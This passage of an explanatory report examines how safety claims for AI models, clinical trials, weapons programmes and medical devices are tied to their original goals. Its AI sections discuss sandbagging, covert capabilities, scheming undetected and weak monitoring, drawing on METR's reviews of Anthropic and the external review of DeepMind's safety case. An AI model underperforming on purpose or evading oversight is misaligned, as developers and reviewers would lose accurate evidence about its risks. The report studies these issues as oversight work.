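The second round works only if the university sets the pass mark beforehand and counts every attempt. If it keeps repeating the test until the route passes, the pass could be due to luck. The new trips should also come from different weeks. The calculation assumes each route's luck is independent, but clear weather could help all 20 routes at once, and could help again if the test is repeated in the same week.

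The 29 trips need no correction if the university chose the route for reasons unrelated to the results, such as students asking for a link between the library and the station. Many real decisions depend partly on the results and partly on other reasons. Engineers might restrict a shuttle to daylight because it did badly at night and because they know its cameras work poorly in the dark. The camera problem makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference between day and night results, but a new set of daytime trips would still be an easy way to check.

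### When failure supports a safety claim

When a model fails at a task, the failure weakens the claim that it can do the task reliably, but supports the inability claim that it cannot use the same ability to do harm.

| Result of 1,000 attempts at a task | Claim that the model does the task reliably | Claim that the model cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | False | Well supported |
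| One success | False | False, unless the success was a fluke or the model had help |
| 999 successes | Well supported for this task and setting | False |

The difference arises because a reliability claim is about how often a system succeeds, while an inability claim is about whether it can succeed at all. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. It would be nearly useless as a product for testing security. But if its attempts are independent and nobody stops them, an attacker who runs it 100 times has a more than 99 percent chance of getting in (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

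Failure is also weaker evidence that a model can't do something than it looks. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time on independent tests would fail 20 in a row about 36 percent of the time. Testers may run the model with poor software, as the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

If a model succeeds even once on a test, that test no longer supports the claim that the model can't cause a particular harm. The developer then needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards would prevent the harm. One success does not always prove that the model is dangerous, because testers usually have to measure inability with safer substitute tasks, such as Anthropic's quick biology tests.

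Missing a goal can strengthen a safety claim. If a lab fails to build an automated researcher and settles for a coding assistant, it has a stronger case that its model cannot do dangerous research without help. If a later model reaches the original goal, that argument no longer holds. The lab will probably announce the success, but it may not revisit older safety arguments that depended on the failure.

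### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends partly on an argument of this kind. One section assesses the danger that Anthropic's models will pursue harmful aims of their own in important settings. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

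Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers put less weight on the models' alignment training and on Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

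The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

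Limited capability is a good reason to call a model low-risk today, because a model that cannot cause a disaster will not cause one, however bad its aims are. But Anthropic's researchers are working to make models more capable, which would remove this reason.

The risk could rise quickly from one model to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1 percent chance that it could then carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the next model has the same alignment and safeguards but a 50 percent chance of being able to carry out such a plan, the risk becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40.

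A better-aligned model may still pose more risk if it is also more capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of its models because it was more capable. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

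Evidence from a weaker model also stops applying. METR (2026) agreed earlier that year that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. It was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record was useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but a more capable model might succeed at something Opus 4.6 could not have attempted.

METR's tests of later models show how hard it has become to support inability claims. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended task, made poor choices about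 what to measure.

By September METR was examining an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The inability claim still held for this model, though the gap between what it could do and full automation had narrowed.

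METR had much better access when it assessed the separate danger that AI will speed up AI research too quickly to control. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because a model can cross that threshold and still be far from causing a catastrophe. However, this means that "low risk" was no longer a reason to believe that the models had stayed below the threshold.

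Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also for METR, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws the broader conclusion that it is hard to set a confident limit on risk even for a period of months. She also objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. Anthropic's report partly answers that objection, since its claims have numbers and it names the models and the date it covers. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. But phrases such as "somewhat likely to be mitigated" contain no number that an outsider could test.

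### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind set out its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro more formally, but outsiders found it hard to tell exactly what the argument covered. DeepMind reasoned that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and also have basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the setting it works in. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

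A dangerous model would need both stealth and awareness, so showing that a model lacks either one would be enough to support the safety claim. If a later model passed the awareness tests but failed the stealth tests, DeepMind could still rely on the stealth results. The argument is therefore stronger than one based on a single test, as long as both abilities are necessary.

The external review appeared in April 2026. Its six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

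The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that accepts a safety case only if no remaining credible doubt could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, to keep the group from settling on one opinion too early. They then checked the logic, described the system as best they could, looked for routes to severe harm and wrote arguments against the case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for supporting evidence. Their first lists already included many of the problems they later studied in detail.

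*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds it unclear whether the broad main claim covered honest mistakes, or people deliberately misusing a model that was also scheming. As an example of harm caused without stealth, the reviewers cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

DeepMind's public position partly explains the vagueness. It has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. In its examples, the permanent destruction of humanity would count, but a single self-driving car crash would not, because fatal crashes happen regularly. The reviewers also understood that DeepMind had worded the main claim broadly on purpose, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. It is reasonable to let society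 decide how much harm is acceptable, but a safety case still has to use some level, or nobody can tell whether the evidence is sufficient.

The system was just as hard to identify. The claim used a template's placeholders, "AI model X in deployment Y", while the tests covered particular models. DeepMind did not specify how many copies would run, how independently they would work or what would happen when it updated the model. Nobody can check whether a system has changed if the original claim did not identify it. A template can help other developers write safety cases, but someone must fill in the blanks before any of the five rules can be applied to it.

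This also weakened the test results. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use, where it might have other tools and more information. DeepMind published its tests, which the reviewers praised, so other researchers can run them with different tools.

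According to the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert level, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will too. But the reviewers note that situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and that planning and understanding other people's beliefs help with ordinary work as well as deception. DeepMind was therefore trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made its model safe. An alert level set well below the danger level can allow for this, but only if models don't improve enough between tests to reach the danger level.

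The reviewers judged DeepMind's paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, which is harsh if the company meant the paper as research. They consider the gaps typical of the field. Their findings matter most to anyone who wants to use the paper's conclusion outside the company.

Two of the reviewers later worked through such a case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They and their colleagues imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They started from DeepMind's safety case but withdrew its assumption about human oversight, because DeepMind's argument had relied on oversight inside an AI lab and a robot maker would have different staff checking different work.

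They also had to consider how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and whether the agent might become more capable during the period the claim covered. Switching off the agent would not remove code already running in customers' robots. A company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the AI model that it could include in its own safety case, but Barrett and colleagues found that the leading AI developers do not currently provide such cases.

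## Rules and records that keep claims tied to goals

A robot maker that wants to rely on an AI developer's safety claim needs to know what the developer first set out to show and what has changed since. Medical researchers, weapons buyers and safety engineers have tried several ways to record original goals and later changes. Writing down the original goal has proved fairly easy, but getting people to compare it with the results has been much harder.

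### Registering outcomes in advance

A clinical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers should enter their primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, in a public registry. All other outcomes are secondary. The dated entry makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering result afterwards and present it as their original target, as the university could do by advertising the one shuttle route that happened to pass.

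*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers reanalysed one trial's data using eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the odds of bleeding in one group were 0.23 times the odds in the other, a very large difference. Under another, they were 0.94 times, which is almost no difference. The original researchers may have reported their trial honestly, but anyone free to pick a definition afterwards could have reported either result.

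*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, a set of rules for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if they say so and give reasons, so the team counted a declared change as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials broke the rules. On average, each trial added more than five outcomes without saying they were new. The team wrote a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

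| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The total of 58 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because a trial could need a letter for leaving out a minor secondary outcome. But 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether.

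The New England Journal said any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry, but that comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. The journal and JAMA also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to accept when so many papers included unplanned ones.

Editors at Annals made a better objection, that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship", since researchers sometimes learn that their first choice was poor. That is a good reason to allow changes, as long as researchers disclose them. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had started and disclosed this in their paper.

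Later studies found similar problems. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports a major mismatch in 76 of 285 trials published in journals on the digestive system and liver. The most common kind was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered, and the sepsis alerts showed that a change of timing alone can turn a failure into a success.

Researchers can also edit their registry entries. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full history of 292 trials at German university hospitals. The primary outcome had changed in 161 trials, though often only in its details, and just two of their papers said so. In 41 trials the researchers had changed the registry entry, so the latest version matched the published paper and only older versions showed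 the change. A registry therefore has to keep every version. For the same reason, *Fortune* needed archived copies to spot the altered figures in OpenAI's Astra announcement.

One remedy is to show peer reviewers the registered outcome. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* (Jones, Adams and colleagues) tested this at 13 journals. Published outcomes matched the registered ones in 40 percent of papers whose reviewers had received the information and 38 percent of the others. With only 173 published papers, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to think that showing reviewers the registered outcome is enough to solve the problem.

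Pressure from journals may help more. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, cite a review of more than 16,000 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. They caution that this does not prove the endorsement was the cause, and careful researchers may prefer those journals. Under the 2025 rules, authors should report and explain any important change made after a trial began, including unplanned outcomes.

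### Extra rules for AI trials

A trial of an AI tool has to record some things that a drug trial does not. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the CONSORT guidelines to cover these, after surveying about 100 experts and holding a vote among 31 of them. Under the extended guidelines, called CONSORT-AI, authors should state the tool's intended use, the version of its algorithm, how people worked with it, how poor-quality input was handled and what errors the tool made. A full safety claim also includes several of these details.

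*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting rules came out. The median trial satisfied 90 percent of the combined checklist, but only 20 percent of trials satisfied the item on the algorithm's version. A paper can therefore score well while leaving out what a hospital needs to tell whether the result applies to the product now on sale. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI.

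The most recent evidence concerns generative AI, mostly chatbots. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 trial reports. Of these, 23 percent fully reported the AI version, none fully reported how the researchers had handled poor-quality input, and only nine cited CONSORT-AI.

These figures do not show whether reporting has improved since the earlier review, because Ko and colleagues marked more strictly. For example, authors got full credit for reporting the version only if they also said whether it had changed during the trial. Some checklist items suit chatbots poorly. A minimum standard of image quality makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, but the equivalent for a patient's typed question is less clear. The checklist also does not cover the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, which can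 change its answers a great deal.

Trial registration also comes too late for a tool built around the wrong data. Kernahan and colleagues advise settling the data and the success criteria before design begins, which would help. They observe that developers often assume better data will arrive but have no plan to get it. They also want papers to report progress on the clinical goal separately from scientific findings. The Groningen back-pain team could have reported that referral letters improved its predictions and, separately, that it had not tested whether patients got better treatment. A hospital manager could understand both statements without reading the whole paper.

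### Keeping the original baseline

The US Congress applies a similar idea to the cost of weapons. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, named after two of its sponsors, the Pentagon must tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline. The law dates from the early 1980s and at first used only the current baseline, which the Pentagon could revise as a programme went along. In 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original baseline and set these thresholds:

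| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Crossing either of a row's thresholds counts as a breach. Suppose a missile's estimated cost rises by 14 percent three times, and officials reset the current baseline after each rise. No single rise reaches the 15 percent threshold, but the missile ends up costing 48 percent more than first planned (1.14³ = 1.48). Congress might have heard nothing under the original law, but the second comparison makes this a significant breach.

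After a critical breach, the Pentagon must cancel the programme unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and has no cheaper alternative. In practice, it can usually find reasons to continue. The air force reported a critical breach in January 2024 on Sentinel, its new nuclear missile. That July the Pentagon certified the programme at an estimated cost of about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, and the law required it to explain the increase. After certifying a programme, the Pentagon may set a new original baseline, but only once it has reported the failure against the old one.

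Replicator almost certainly fell outside this law, which covers large programmes, usually those with billions of dollars in purchases. Replicator spread a much smaller budget across many products. Congress has also exempted projects, even large ones, that use special fast routes for building prototypes or fielding equipment.

The law would have been a poor test of Replicator anyway, because it tracks unit cost instead of deliveries. It can reveal a cut in the number ordered. For example, if developing a drone costs $50 million and each one costs $100,000 to build, the unit cost of 1,000 drones is $150,000. An order for 500 would raise that to $200,000, a 33 percent increase, which is a critical breach. But if the Pentagon still planned to buy all 1,000 and received them a year late, the unit cost might not change. A version of the law for rapid programmes would need to compare the number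 delivered with the original number and date. The Pentagon could send the figures to Congress in secret if necessary.

### Approving changes before they happen

A fixed baseline works less well for software that its makers expect to improve every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

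In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release an update without another submission only if the update is on the list and passes its tests.

A program might look for signs of a stroke in brain scans and move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more scans, provided it catches at least as many strokes as before and raises no more false alarms. The plan might also let it accept images from another make of scanner after a specified test.

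The manufacturer could not use the plan to turn the program into one that diagnoses strokes by itself, because that would be a new intended use. When the program only sorts the list, a radiologist still reads a scan in which it missed a stroke, though perhaps later than ideal. If the program made the diagnosis alone, the same mistake could send a patient home untreated. Its error rate might be identical in both cases, so passing the planned tests would not show that the new use was safe, and the FDA would have to weigh the benefits and risks again.

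The law also preserves a baseline for judging new devices. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates that the FDA never reviewed individually could become the standard for other companies' products.

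The FDA finished its main guidance on AI change plans only in December 2024, so there is little evidence yet on how well these plans protect patients. Their most obvious weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed, though FDA inspectors can ask for the records. The plans also cannot stop hospitals from gradually using a program in ways that nobody intended. If radiologists become so busy that they stop reading the scans at the bottom of the list, the program is in effect making diagnoses, even though its software has not changed.

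### Updating a safety case

Safety cases can cover unplanned changes, but only if someone keeps them up to date. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, write that the car industry often treats the safety argument as something to finish after the design work. They warn that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. The medical teams similarly fitted their goals to the available records. Loba and colleagues would start the argument alongside the first design and keep revising it after the vehicle is on the road.

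A safety case should state the conditions under which each claim holds, the evidence for it, and what would prompt someone to re-examine it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for doing this and illustrates it with a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. It slows down if radiation exceeds one limit, stops and waits for rescue if radiation exceeds a higher limit, and ends the mission if its battery runs low.

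In this method, software monitors check the assumptions behind the claims while the robot works. A claim is reopened if the sensors stop behaving as the engineers assumed, or if the claim's confidence score drops below a set level such as 0.95.

Suppose the engineers fit a new radiation sensor that uses more power and takes readings half as often. The update would go like this:

1. The engineers gather the details of the new sensor, the robot's logs, any incident reports and any claims that the monitors have already reopened.
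2. They follow the links from each claim to its evidence and mark the claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. The claim about the order of the four stops is still valid, because its evidence does not depend on the sensor. The claims about slowing and stopping are uncertain, since the robot may now notice radiation later. The battery claim is invalid, because its evidence assumed the old sensor's power use.
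3. They decide how to replace the missing evidence, giving priority to the claims that matter most for safety and taking the cost of each test into account. Here they rerun an automated mathematical check of slowing and stopping, and send the robot on test patrols to measure its battery use.
4. The check succeeds, but on the patrols the battery runs dangerously low before the robot can end its mission safely. The engineers make it give up at a higher charge and repeat the patrols.
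5. They attach the new results to the three affected claims, give each claim a new version number and adjust the monitors.

The engineers found a problem that a general statement such as "the robot is safe" would have hidden, and they did not have to prove everything again. If the repeat patrols had also failed, the engineers would have had to shorten the route or withdraw the battery claim.

So far this is mostly a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before a robot enters service, and even there engineers must link some of the results by hand. They cite earlier research which found that people maintain most safety cases manually, at high cost and with frequent errors, and that engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects. If engineers mark every claim as uncertain after every update, the links save no work.

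The method is harder to apply when a company builds its product on someone else's AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that the supplier may change the model without telling the company, which then would not know to reopen its claims. Buyers could ask for a fixed version or for notice of every update. The same paper proposes a registry of checked safety cases, so that regulators could compare versions and trace changes. The registry would also help with the triggers that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted, because outsiders would know when one had occurred.

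### What these records cost

All these rules could discourage learning if people treat any change as a failure. A researcher who expects punishment for missing a target has a reason to choose an easy or vague one. In the study of digestive and liver trials, 27 of the 312 registered trials had primary outcomes too imprecise to compare with the published paper. Replicator's target of "multiple thousands" was also vague, partly because of secrecy. Penalising undisclosed changes while allowing open ones would be better. CONSORT's written rules take this approach, but few journals in the COMPare study enforced them.

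Records can also turn into paperwork that nobody uses. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Readers could not tell which plan was the real one. A single dated record of each goal that outsiders relied on would be more useful than more forms.

The hardest problem is that developers usually control the evidence. An independent registry costs little and can prove what a company promised and when, but not whether the company counted every crash or ran every test. Even in medicine, Goldacre's team could find a public protocol from before the trial for only 29 of the 67 studies. To check AI companies' claims, an outside body would need access to test results and logs, much as METR had access to some of Anthropic's unpublished examples. That access is expensive and can expose trade secrets or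 dangerous information, so it makes most sense for systems that could do serious harm.

### A template for reporting a changed goal

An organisation could report most changes to its goals on one page. It should fill in the page before it advertises the new result and keep old versions of the page public. The right-hand column shows how the university might do this for its shuttle.

| What to report | Example |
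|---|---|
| Original success criterion | A year of service to every address in town, day and night, with no staff on board |
| New criterion and date of change | A year of service on a six-stop loop, in dry daylight, with an attendant; changed in March |
| Reason, and results known at the time | The cameras work poorly in the dark, and the shuttle had already failed its night tests |
| Latest result on the original criterion | No night trips across town without an attendant |
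| Safety claims withdrawn | "As safe as a bus with a human driver" |
| Safety claims that remain, with evidence | No injuries in 20,000 loops on the current software; the attendant pressed the stop button 40 times |
| What will trigger a new review | An injury, new driving software, another stop or the removal of the attendant |
| Who can check | The city transport office, which keeps a dated copy of this page and can inspect the trip logs |
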